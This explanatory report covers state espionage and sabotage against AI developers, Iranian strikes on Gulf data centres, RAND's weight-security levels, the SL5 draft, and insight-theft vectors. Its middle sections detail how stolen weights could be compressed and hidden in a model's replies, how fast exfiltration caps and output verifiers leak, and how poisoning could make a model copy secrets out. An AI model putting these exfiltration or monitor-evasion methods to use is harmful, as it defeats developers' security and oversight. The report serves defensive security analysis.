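# Hostile state operations against AI developers below the level of armed conflict

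## What these attacks are and what an AI developer has to protect

A sub-threshold operation is a hostile act by a state or its proxy that falls short of an armed attack, which is force grave enough to give the victim state a right of self-defence under the UN Charter. A proxy is a company, criminal group or individual acting for a state or with its tolerance. Theft of secrets, sabotage, intrusion into computer networks and propaganda that hides its sponsor can all qualify. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence are attractive targets because a few of them hold technology that governments now treat as a source of economic and military power. Most of the public evidence concerns Chinese operations against US companies, but each country accuses the other, and Chinese developers have much the same things to protect.

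Officials more often speak of the "grey zone" or hybrid warfare, though they do not quite agree on what these terms cover. The terms of reference for *Defence in the Grey Zone*, an inquiry by the UK House of Commons Defence Committee, describe coercive activities that fall below "perceived thresholds for military action" and cut across the responsibilities of different parts of government. Elisabeth Braw of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, gave UK Parliament a simpler definition, which was aggression by states or their proxies against other countries or their interests by means short of armed force. Calvin Bailey, a member of the committee, acknowledged at another hearing that there is no agreed definition.

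The word "perceived" matters in the committee's version because the threshold lies wherever the victim's government would decide to answer with force, and the attacker has to guess where that is. In UK Defence Journal's *UK officials urge stronger deterrence against hybrid threats*, Paul Wyatt, a senior official at the UK Ministry of Defence, said adversaries aim for harm that they judge to be below the level of Article 5, NATO's collective-defence clause. A submission that UK Parliament published for the same inquiry extends the definition to include attempts to blur or move the threshold, and to frustrate a coherent response by choosing acts that involve several departments. Attacks on an AI company fit that last pattern well, because an employee who copies files is a matter for the police, an intrusion goes to a cyber-security agency, and a contaminated dataset may be nobody's responsibility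 in government.

### Why states choose such operations

Deniability is the reason commentators give most often, but convincing denials are now rare, according to *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018). The paper attributes this to changes in technology and the media and to the rise of special forces and private military companies, and argues that leaders have responded by embracing "implausible deniability". It treats covert action as simply unacknowledged interference in the affairs of others. Everyone may have a fair idea who did it, but as long as the state does not own up, the victim's government has to make a case for attribution (establishing who carried out an operation and whether a state answers for it) before it can act, and its allies have a reason to hesitate.

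Proxies add to the doubt. RUSI's *Covert Wars, Criminal Gangs, and the ‘New Threat’ Environment*, a commentary from a London defence institute, cites a murder-for-hire plot against an Iranian dissident, which it attributes to Iran's intelligence ministry. The US Department of Justice charged three people over the plot in January 2024. A state willing to do this could presumably also hire proxies to steal an AI developer's files.

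Attacks on AI systems may also be hard to recognise as attacks. Scott Pleasants, a US Army Reserve officer, makes this argument in Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026). If a model that inspects factory parts starts passing defective ones because someone has tampered with it, the result looks like a software fault. An intruder who feeds false readings to a data centre's scheduling software can make it assign more jobs to chips that are already hot, which looks to engineers like a cooling problem. Pleasants adds that a corrupted model could run for months or years before anyone noticed, and that corruption in a widely used model would spread to every product built on it.

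Pleasants argues from analogy, and his main precedent fits the grey zone poorly because it happened during open war. In October 2022, Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit, tripped circuit breakers in Ukraine's power grid while missiles were falling on Ukrainian cities. Pleasants names no state that has done the equivalent to an AI cluster, and he closes by urging readers to prepare before an adversary demonstrates the capability.

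Low cost is the second attraction of these attacks. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a report by Gladstone AI, a US consultancy with ties to the federal government, which described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times, puts an AI data centre at $50 billion or more per gigawatt of capacity. The comparison is limited because the $20,000 presumably leaves out the years a state may spend training people and studying a target. By Pleasants's own account, Sandworm needed months of study before it tampered with a circuit breaker. Espionage is cheap mainly compared with developing the same technology independently.

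A military response is also unlikely. Stealing a file kills no one and causes no physical damage, and a government that responded with missiles would look like the aggressor. *Misperceptions of Covert Action*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of Cormac and Aldrich's article, says these methods have historically met with impunity. That is about right for military retaliation, though governments do prosecute and impose sanctions.

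### How developers build and sell a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. The best-known examples are large language models, which take in text (and often images or sound) and produce text in reply. To make one, a developer first gathers a very large amount of writing, computer code and other material, some from the public web and some under licence, and filters out whatever is low quality.

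Next comes training, in which software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment, and then adjusts the numbers inside the model very slightly to make the right answer more probable. The software repeats this over trillions of fragments. The resulting numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model with modest supporting code. A trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

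After this stage, a model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. The developer therefore trains it further on example answers written by people, on people's ratings of its replies, and on tasks such as programming problems where software can check the result. Its researchers also run many smaller experiments to find out which data mixture, design and training schedule give the best results for a given amount of computing. These experiments produce algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that let a developer train a better model with the same resources. Some of this knowledge is in code and internal documents, but much of it, including the knowledge of what failed, is in people's heads.

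All of it depends on heavy industry. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model of national AI power by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, and gives estimates for individual sites. Project Rainier in Indiana, which Amazon runs for the developer Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws about 751 megawatts. OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts. These buildings are at known addresses, and they depend on pumps and water as much as on electricity because the densest cabinets of chips need liquid cooling.

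The developer sells access to the finished model by loading copies of the weights onto servers, where customers send requests through an app or through an interface for other companies' software. Customers pay by subscription or by the volume of text, and they receive only the model's outputs. The servers often belong to another company, so the security of the weights depends partly on that company. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Anthropic's model Claude runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS). Some developers, including several of the leading Chinese ones, publish their weights for anyone to download. Nobody needs to steal those weights, but the developers' unpublished models, training data and methods are still valuable.

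### What this exposes

Each step of that process leaves something for an attacker to go after.

| Asset | How an attacker goes after it | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Theft: exfiltration (moving stolen data out of the victim's systems) from the developer's servers or a cloud company's | A working frontier model without the cost of training it |
| Algorithmic insights | Theft: an insider's copying, or an intruder's reading of code and documents | Better models from the attacker's own chips |
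| Training data | Theft of costly collections; sabotage by data poisoning (placing material in training data so that the resulting model misbehaves) | Raw material for a rival model, or a hidden fault in the victim's |
| Computing facilities | Sabotage of chips, power, cooling or control software | Delay to a rival's training and loss of service to its customers |
| Staff | Theft through recruitment, bribery or coercion; sabotage by a planted insider; influence through intimidation | Trusted access, and know-how that no document holds |
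| Outputs sold to customers | Theft by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) | An approximation of the model without a break-in |
| Public consent to build | Influence: a covert campaign, one that hides who runs it, to stir up opposition | Slower construction and tighter rules for a rival |

Stolen insights may be a greater loss than stolen weights, though people tend to think of the weights first. RAND, a US research institute, has a scale that rates a developer's defences by how capable a weight thief they could stop. Stolen weights give the thief one model, which newer ones soon overtake, whereas stolen insights improve every model the thief trains until the methods go out of date. Insights are also harder to guard, since an engineer can carry them to a new job without copying anything.

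In distillation, the attacker sends questions to a developer's model, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This is unusual because the attacker uses the model as any customer would, so the developer could stop it completely only if it stopped serving customers. Pleasants points out that distillation requires no access to the developer's systems and leaves no obvious forensic trace.

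Poisoning looks alarming partly because of a research finding reported by Help Net Security. The number of bad samples needed to corrupt a large language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows, so a bigger dataset does not dilute the poison. An attacker must still get those samples past the developer's filters and produce an effect that serves a state's purpose, which the finding does not address. The Maryland and Sandia researchers left both poisoning and tampering with the chip supply chain out of their model for later work, and the model is a qualitative map of dependencies with no numerical simulation.

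An AI developer also has to protect public consent, because a data centre needs permits, power lines and water, and voters and local councils can refuse all of them. The same researchers observe that a rival state can amplify existing resentment of AI and of the electrical and water projects that supply it. Because that resentment exists with or without foreign involvement, public consent is the hardest asset in the table to defend without treating honest critics as enemy agents.

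Attacking a developer is different from misusing its product to attack somebody else. If a state has a chatbot help write malware against a bank, for example, the victim is the bank rather than the developer.

### Where the boundary lies: Iran and the Gulf data centres

The most destructive attacks on AI-related facilities so far fall outside the definition because they were part of an armed conflict. On 28 February 2026 US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against Gulf states, as Reuters reported in Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* dates the attacks on the data centres to 1 March. In *Iran's revenge*, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press that, according to Amazon, drones directly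 hit two AWS centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region.

Around the start of April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened US technology companies in the region, and a day later a strike hit an Amazon facility in Bahrain, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. By 6 April the Guards had released a video promising the "complete and utter annihilation" of OpenAI's planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the US attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). No strike on the campus followed. A ceasefire of 17 June collapsed in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise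 missiles*. Iranian fire then hit two more sites in Bahrain, at Askar on 18 and 21 July and at Zallaq on 22 and 24 July. Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon* gives these dates, citing the conflict monitor ACLED.

The damage has lasted. In mid-September AWS told customers that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three zones in the Emirates, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The Emirates are now considering dispersed and underground sites for their own large AI project.

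These strikes crossed the threshold of armed conflict because Iran used missiles and armed drones in open hostilities and acknowledged doing so. Its Fars News Agency claimed that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site in March to identify the part such centres play in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military does run some workloads on AWS, including Claude, though Kahn found it unknown whether the strikes affected any of them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, says that losing some of the chillers is enough to take a data centre fully offline. If malware that no government admitted to planting had caused the cooling at one of these sites to fail in peacetime, customers would have suffered a similar outage, but the operation would have been sub-threshold unless the harm was grave enough to amount to an armed attack.

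An operation can fall below the threshold of armed conflict even if it happens during a war. The Defence Committee's inquiry noted that in Ukraine grey-zone activity has gone on alongside conventional fighting. If Iranian agents had quietly copied a developer's research in the same weeks as the missile strikes, the theft would still have been a sub-threshold operation.

### How much the public record can bear

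The facts were hard to establish even in the Gulf, where there were burning buildings to photograph. Fars described a deliberate attack on the Bahrain site in March, Amazon said a drone had come down nearby, and Help Net Security reported debris from a drone that had been shot down. In July, Iranian state-linked media announced the destruction of Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). According to Clubic, Bloomberg then compared the Guards' photographs with European satellite images and could confirm damage at Askar and Zallaq, but not its extent. Satellite images can't be used this way to check a claim that someone has copied a file.

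For theft, poisoning and covert influence, the public has to rely on developers, government agencies, security vendors and court files, and the people behind each have their own interests. Developers choose which incidents to disclose. A US company that accuses a Chinese rival of copying its model may be right, but it also stands to gain if Washington restricts that rival. Government agencies publish warnings but keep the evidence secret, and they have budgets and foreign policies to defend. Security vendors count attacks among their own customers, by their own definitions, and sell products to stop them. Court files are the most reliable of the four, since a prosecutor has to show evidence and a defendant can contest it. But they cover only the people whom investigators caught, and an indictment stays untested if the defendant never appears in court.

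Companies and agencies have reasons to exaggerate state theft, but the most skilful thefts go undetected, and some victims keep quiet to protect their share price. At most a few intelligence services know how often states steal from AI developers.

Arnold's essay is a fairly typical example of how the public case is made. Arnold, a political scientist who argues for much stricter government control of AI laboratories, writes that Chinese intelligence services are "very likely" targeting them. He relies on Gladstone AI for evidence that the laboratories are vulnerable. By his account, Gladstone AI reported that Chinese intelligence capabilities "probably" already provide access to critical intellectual property, including model weights. To show the scale of the threat, he quotes a former FBI director's remark that the bureau opened a new China-related counterintelligence investigation every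 12 hours, but that figure is not specific to AI companies. His strongest evidence is the US indictment of a Chinese national over an alleged plot to steal AI technology from Google, though the charges were still unproven when he wrote.

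## Keeping model weights from being stolen

Gladstone AI believes that Chinese intelligence services can probably already reach model weights. This is hard to assess without a way to compare a developer's defences with an attacker's abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides two scales for this, which later work has adopted. They rate attackers' operational capacity from OC1 to OC5 and defences' security level from SL1 to SL5. A system at a given security level should stop an attacker with the same number.

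RAND's study focused on weights because they contain the result of all the money, data and research that went into training, and because they are unusually practical to defend. The files are very large, and hardly anyone needs to read or copy them, even if millions of people use the model. The study did not cover the security of model architectures, training data or source code.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

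| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Ordinary good practice, such as access controls, multifactor authentication and prompt updates |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whoever is vulnerable | Encrypted weights on servers only, a check on every copy, outside security reviews |
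| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with direct access, interfaces that make copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions, including many intelligence agencies | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: the handful of operations that the most capable states put first | Complete network isolation, protection equivalent to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

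RAND describes SL1 to SL4 systems as able to "likely thwart" the attackers matched to each level, but makes a weaker claim for SL5, the highest level, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

The scale is based on a catalogue of 38 attack vectors, or ways to reach the weights or get part of the way to them, in nine categories. Four are familiar from ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance through a forgotten copy on a less secure machine. Three more involve people, premises and suppliers. Another covers wiretaps and access to networks that have no internet connection, and the last covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new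 but likely, or if several of them said that it happens but the evidence is secret.

RAND then asked its experts to rate how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The ratings reflected how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security, allowing for whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. An operation counted as a success if it made real progress towards the weights, even if further steps remained. The experts gave first estimates, commented on provisional scores and debated them in workshops, though most dealt with only a minority of the attacks. The published scores are RAND's judgement of where expert opinion centred, and RAND overruled anyone who called an attack infeasible when there was evidence that it had happened. RAND placed each defensive measure at the lowest level whose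 attackers scored above 1 for the attack it was meant to counter.

The scale is a structured summary of expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. Those 14 knew the systems first-hand, but their employers have an interest in what counts as adequate protection.

The experts also disagreed most about states. They largely agreed about conventional hacking and about OC1 to OC3, but differed widely over side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a machine's timing or radio emissions, and over whether attackers have large stocks of undisclosed software flaws. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Eight of the 38 vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals may never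 have considered them.

RAND suspects that its scores are too low. Many of the national security people it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scores also assume that the attacker is a foreign state that has to work in secret. A developer based in a country whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil would find it much harder to protect its weights, and presumably so would a company that puts a data centre in such a country.

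A developer can't move up the security scale by offsetting weak defenses against one kind of attack with strong defenses against another, because each kind is a separate route to the same files. Excellent software security, for example, won't stop a bribed employee or protect a spare copy that nobody remembered to delete.

### The draft SL5 standard

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unattainable for the time being, and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft written for the task force, dated March and released in May. It covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as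 buildings, chips and staff vetting. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

One design for protecting weights puts a closed network inside another. The outer network, where researchers work and AI models run experimental code, has no connection to the internet. It contains weight enclaves, which are isolated groups of machines that hold the weights of protected models. All work that needs direct access to the weights happens in an enclave, including training, running the model and studying its internals. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run there. Each enclave is confined to one facility, and no network may link two enclaves directly. Transfers that exceed the limit on outgoing data must travel on encrypted drives.

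The weights also need protection from the enclave's own computers, in case an attacker has taken those over. The AI chip should receive data encrypted, lock the host computer out of the relevant memory, decrypt the data internally and encrypt it again before the host can access it. Current chips fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on the host's main processor, and chip makers don't claim that commercial designs withstand physical attack. Such features take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues want AI developers to press chip makers for them now, while the next designs can still be changed.

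Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so an intruder who has defeated every other control unnoticed still cannot remove the model in a useful amount of time. This works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately need to leave. A developer can reduce those outputs by processing results inside the enclave and sending out a summary, or by removing the long reasoning that some models write before they answer.

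In addition to the cap, the developer accounts for the bandwidth in use, compares traffic with its normal pattern, searches for hidden messages and keeps tamper-evident records of the checks on what its chips are running. It also monitors staff, and watches those with more access more closely. There are five tiers of vetting. Only people in the top tier may enter the protected areas unescorted, and even they must have a second authorised person present. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure that a private employer can vet people well enough against an attacker of this class, and they leave open whether government would have to be involved.

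#### What it costs in productivity

Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because every program must be tested and signed first. Training one model across several sites might become infeasible. The draft suggests that the sites exchange their updates once a day on physical drives, but it calls this workaround speculative. The protected rooms would have no wireless devices or video calls, and normally no windows.

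Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their internals already fails RAND's SL3 rules, because it reads the weights in full. Those rules allow up to 100 people flexible but output-limited access, up to 50 people direct access on an isolated network, and up to 20 people the ability to make copies. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the number of people with authorised access to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

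The largest drawback is probably commercial. No part of the SL5 network is open to the public, so a developer could not sell online access to a model kept only there. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose best models are worth more used internally than sold. Once the developer sells access to such a model, copies of the weights are on internet-connected servers, where the enclave no longer protects them. RAND makes a similar exception for production use at SL5 and recommends research into specialised hardware to close the gap.

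### Putting numbers on the outbound limit

Developers commonly serve models at less than two bytes per weight. At one byte each, a model with a trillion weights takes up 1 TB. If an attacker who controls the server has to hide the theft in normal outgoing traffic and can send only 10 KB per second unnoticed, the transfer takes about 3.2 years, by which time newer models will have overtaken this one. If the attacker first compresses the weights tenfold, it takes about 116 days.

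Is 10 KB per second a sensible guess? Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, built a fuller version of the same calculation. Their formula for the time in days is

$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}$$

where $M$ is the size of the model in bits, $c$ is the fraction left after compression, $E$ is the output each user receives per day, $N$ is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and $s$ is the share of that output which can carry hidden data. They assume a service with 100 million daily users, of which the attacker controls at most 200,000, with ten pages of text per user and a tenth of the output usable. That comes to 600 MB a day, or about 7 KB per second, so the round figure is about right for a large text service.

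Brown and colleagues use an example model with 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each. An attacker who hid the weights in the text sent to users would need 6,000 days to steal them all, or about 188 days if they were compressed 32-fold. If each user also received one image a day, the theft would take 118 days without compression and just under four with it, because images are so much bigger than text. The kind of output a service sends its users therefore matters as much as how far the weights can be compressed. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model's servers physically separate from those that assemble images and audio, so that an attacker on the language model's servers could hide the weights only in their smaller output.

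The same arithmetic shows how tight a hardware cap has to be. RAND's example cap for SL4 is 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, though it calls for more research on the right threshold. For a 1 TB model, this allows 50 GB a year, or 1.6 KB per second. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 20 years to take the uncompressed weights, but only two years after tenfold compression. To account for this, RAND advises developers who set such limits to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are in memory. This lowers the cap to about 160 bytes, or some 26 words of plain text, per second.

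A research team whose results stay mostly inside the enclave might be able to work with that, but a public service could not. In Brown and colleagues' example, 100 million users receive about 3 TB of text a day, three times the size of the 1 TB model. RAND reports a heated debate over output limits. Some experts thought them extremely useful with few drawbacks, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The two groups may have had different systems in mind. Thiergart and colleagues propose no specific limit and leave each developer to work one out from the size of its model and the attacker it fears.

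### How far can a thief compress the weights?

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, so the compressed version has to work immediately. Existing methods shrink models about fourfold with little loss in performance. A thief, however, can accept weights that barely work on arrival and repair them later on other machines. Brown and colleagues tested how much this helps by replacing small groups of weights with approximations drawn from a shared list of patterns, then retraining the damaged model on public text.

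The main test used Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights. It originally scored 56.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 percent. After compression to 1.15 bits per weight and retraining on a billion tokens (words or parts of words), it scored 54.9 percent. The retraining used about 0.01 percent as much text as the original training. A model with random weights scored 25.6 percent after the same retraining, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed weights. The reported compression is 16-fold, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is nearer 14-fold.

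Results on the larger Qwen2-7B were less impressive. Its score fell from 70.5 to 65.5 at about 3 bits per weight, where an existing method did just as well, and to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits. But this model got a twentieth of the retraining, so the test can't show whether larger models are harder to compress or just need more retraining.

Brown and colleagues argue that larger models are easier to compress, and their claims of around 100-fold compression depend on it. The evidence for this is much weaker. For Llama-3-70B, they measured how much the compressed weights differed from the originals and found very little error at 0.1 bits per weight, which would be 160-fold compression, but they did not run full evaluations on that model. A small average error doesn't guarantee that a model still works, and the error also looks smaller if the weights are small, as they tend to be in wider networks.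 For the smallest model whose performance they traced in detail, they put the steep drop in performance at 0.1 bits per weight in one passage and at 0.5 to 0.6 in another.

All these factors are relative to two-byte weights. The 1 TB example already includes one halving, so each factor is half as large there.

| Bits per weight | Reduction from 1 TB | Time at 10 KB per second | Evidence that the model still works |
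|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 1,157 days | Starting point |
| 3.01 | 2.7-fold | 435 days | Qwen2-7B lost 5 points on MMLU |
| 1.15 | 7-fold | 166 days | Qwen2-1.5B lost 1.6 points |
| 1 | 8-fold | 145 days | The "16-fold" headline figure |
| 0.16 | 50-fold | 23 days | The "100-fold" claim, mostly from errors in the weights |
| 0.1 | 80-fold | 14 days | Llama-3-70B, errors in the weights only |

A defender would be prudent to plan for tenfold, which is close to what the experiments support and matches RAND's advice. The two-week figure is a reason to test a large model properly, but it is not yet a measured risk.

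A longer theft gives the defender more chances to notice it. With a fixed chance $p$ of detection each day, a theft that lasts $T$ days succeeds with probability $(1-p)^T$. Brown and colleagues set $p$ at 0.1 percent, though they admit the figure depends heavily on the situation. At that rate, the full 3.2-year theft would go unnoticed 31 percent of the time, and a 116-day theft 89 percent of the time. If the developer raises its daily chance of detection to 1 percent, the 116-day theft succeeds only 31 percent of the time. A tenfold increase in the daily chance of detection therefore almost exactly offsets a tenfold compression of the model, and it may well be easier to achieve than a tenfold cut in what customers receive. The formula leaves out the possibility that a busier thief is easier to spot, and that compressing a huge model on the victim's own machines might attract attention.

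The paper also tests three ways to alter the weights to help the defender. One was to train a model to resist compression, which made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Another was to scramble the weights at intervals so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. This looked promising until the paper's own tests found a way to reverse the scrambling for a single layer, though recovering a whole model this way was much harder.

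They prefer the third, a hidden watermark that records when and where a given copy of the weights was in use. It takes a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. It can't stop a theft, but it might help to prove one afterwards. The test was mild, because the thief described in the same paper retrains on up to a billion tokens after compression has already distorted the weights. They also did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

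### Checking that replies are honest

A service that has to send out terabytes cannot rely on a tight cap on outbound data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect stolen data hidden in the model's replies. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number, the seed, which the provider can record. Running the model again with the same prompt and seed should give the same reply. An attacker who hides data in the text has to change some tokens, and a second run will expose the changes.

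In their design, the provider logs every prompt, reply and seed. A separate verification server re-runs a random sample with a trusted copy of the model and scores how likely each token is to be the model's genuine output, and security staff investigate discrepancies. Checking typically has three to five times the throughput of generation, because the server can process every position of a finished reply in one pass, whereas a model generates a reply one token at a time.

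Verification is difficult because honest runs don't match perfectly. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of operations and how busy they are, so at about 2 percent of positions more than one next token is possible. An attacker can hide data there. The maximum that could get through can be calculated from the number of tokens the verifier would accept at each position. The attacker can hide nothing where the verifier would accept only one token, and one bit where the verifier would accept two.

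Experiments on four open models with between 3 and 30 billion weights measured how much hidden data could leave in a model's replies without being detected. They used 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, hidden data could make up less than 0.5 percent of the information in the traffic, which would slow a theft more than 200-fold. For a 1 TB model and roughly 1 TB of traffic a day, the minimum time for an undetected theft rises from about a day to more than 200 days.

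That calculation assumes the weights can't be compressed. If the thief can shrink them tenfold, the theft takes 20 days instead of 200. Half a percent of 1 TB a day is 58 KB per second, nearly six times the rate in the earlier example. The actual leak would probably be well below that limit, but a busy service would still need other defences.

These experiments did not include a live attacker. The ceiling comes from honest replies to ordinary prompts, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a motivated adversary might find prompts and settings that leave more room to hide data. They also assume that the verification server and the logs are sound, that the attacker can't predict which replies the server will check, and that the weights can leave only through replies. The verifier would not detect a thief who carries off a drive or uploads the weights through an employee's laptop.

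The rate of false alarms is also uncertain. The paper's abstract gives it as below 1 percent, and the body gives it as 0.01 percent. If this is a rate per token, as the scoring suggests, a 500-token reply would trigger five false flags on average at 1 percent, while at 0.01 percent about one such reply in twenty would trigger a flag. The paper leaves each security team to decide how many flags, across which users or machines, should set off an investigation.

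### What developers promise and what they can deliver

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are among the voluntary policies that tie a model's protection to how dangerous its capabilities are. RAND observed in 2024 that such policies often define a security level by the attackers it should stop, but that they did not yet set out concrete security plans. It is useful to check which attackers any such policy leaves out.

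On RAND's scale, a commitment to SL2 does not cover theft by insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A commitment to SL3 covers theft by criminals and disgruntled employees, but not even the standard operations of a leading intelligence agency, and presumably not theft by an employee whom such an agency has recruited or planted. A company can therefore keep a commitment to SL3 and still lose its weights to a state.

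Outside assessments suggest that protection against the strongest states is still years away. In 2024, RAND's experts believed that many organisations had already adopted many of the measures at the lower security levels. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues present SL5 as a goal for 2028 or 2029 and list the lack of suitable chips among their open questions. They thank security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing, but note that contributors do not necessarily endorse the draft. Contributing also does not commit either company to build anything. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, present their method mainly as a step from SL3 to SL4. They say it extends the time a covert theft takes from minutes and hours to days and years.

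None of these groups rated a company by name. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service cannot meet SL4's storage rules, though a more specialised service might. Anthropic's Claude runs on Amazon's cloud, but an outsider can't tell which kind of service this is without knowing the terms on which Amazon stores the weights.

No government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the closed weights of a frontier model. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024. It attributes neither leak to a state. The lack of a confirmed theft is only mildly reassuring, because RAND says most intrusions by the most advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

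## Protecting research secrets from insiders and intruders

A cap on outgoing data does almost nothing to protect a research secret, because the secret takes up so little data. Even under the stricter cap that RAND's advice implies for a 1 TB model, someone could send out a 500-word description of a new training method in 20 seconds, and an employee could just as easily explain it in conversation.

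*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's work on model weights to research secrets. It defines algorithmic insights to include ways to train a model and ways to run a finished one cheaply, but not weights, raw data or public knowledge.

### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

A developer can keep model weights on a few servers, but it can't confine a training method this way because engineers need the code to do their jobs, discuss the results in chats and slide decks, and remember what they learned. An insight's exposure depends on its size, how many people need it, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product.

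Even the most valuable insights can be easy to steal. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is a compact idea, and experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that something like it could leak through an overheard phone call.

Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief who obtained two years of that progress could match a rival's model with an eighth of the computing it would otherwise need. This is an upper limit on what theft could bring, since much of the progress came from published research and no single secret contains all of it. The thief would also need chips, data and capable engineers to use a stolen method, though a thief without them could sell it to someone who has them.

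### The 44 attack vectors

RAND's catalogue for insights has 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as the one for weights. Thirty-eight come from the earlier study. The six new ones are

- drawing secrets out of an employee in friendly conversation
- learning them from former employees
- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
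- poisoning training data so that a model later copies secrets to somewhere less secure.

Most of these techniques are old. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which the Americans found only in 1952. Bugs like this are of little use for stealing weights, but a microphone in the room where researchers review their results could pick up an entire research secret.

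The experts worried most about human intelligence, meaning recruitment, deception and careless talk. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and weaknesses in outside software. These attacks work mainly because the defender has made a mistake.

These are the opinions of only 20 experts, ten who attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who contributed in writing. Only one had expertise in AI research, while three had expertise in human intelligence attacks, so the panel was better placed to imagine attacks than to judge how the defences would affect a research team. The ranking is also hard to check because the appendix that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite for the full scores covers a different subject.

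### What each security level asks of a laboratory

The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the attacker categories OC1 to OC5 that RAND used for weights. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it and assumes the weight protections of the same-numbered security level (SL). A developer may still choose different levels for each, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights, if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights.

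| Level | What the laboratory adds | What changes for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Multifactor login, encryption, software that detects intrusions | Very little |
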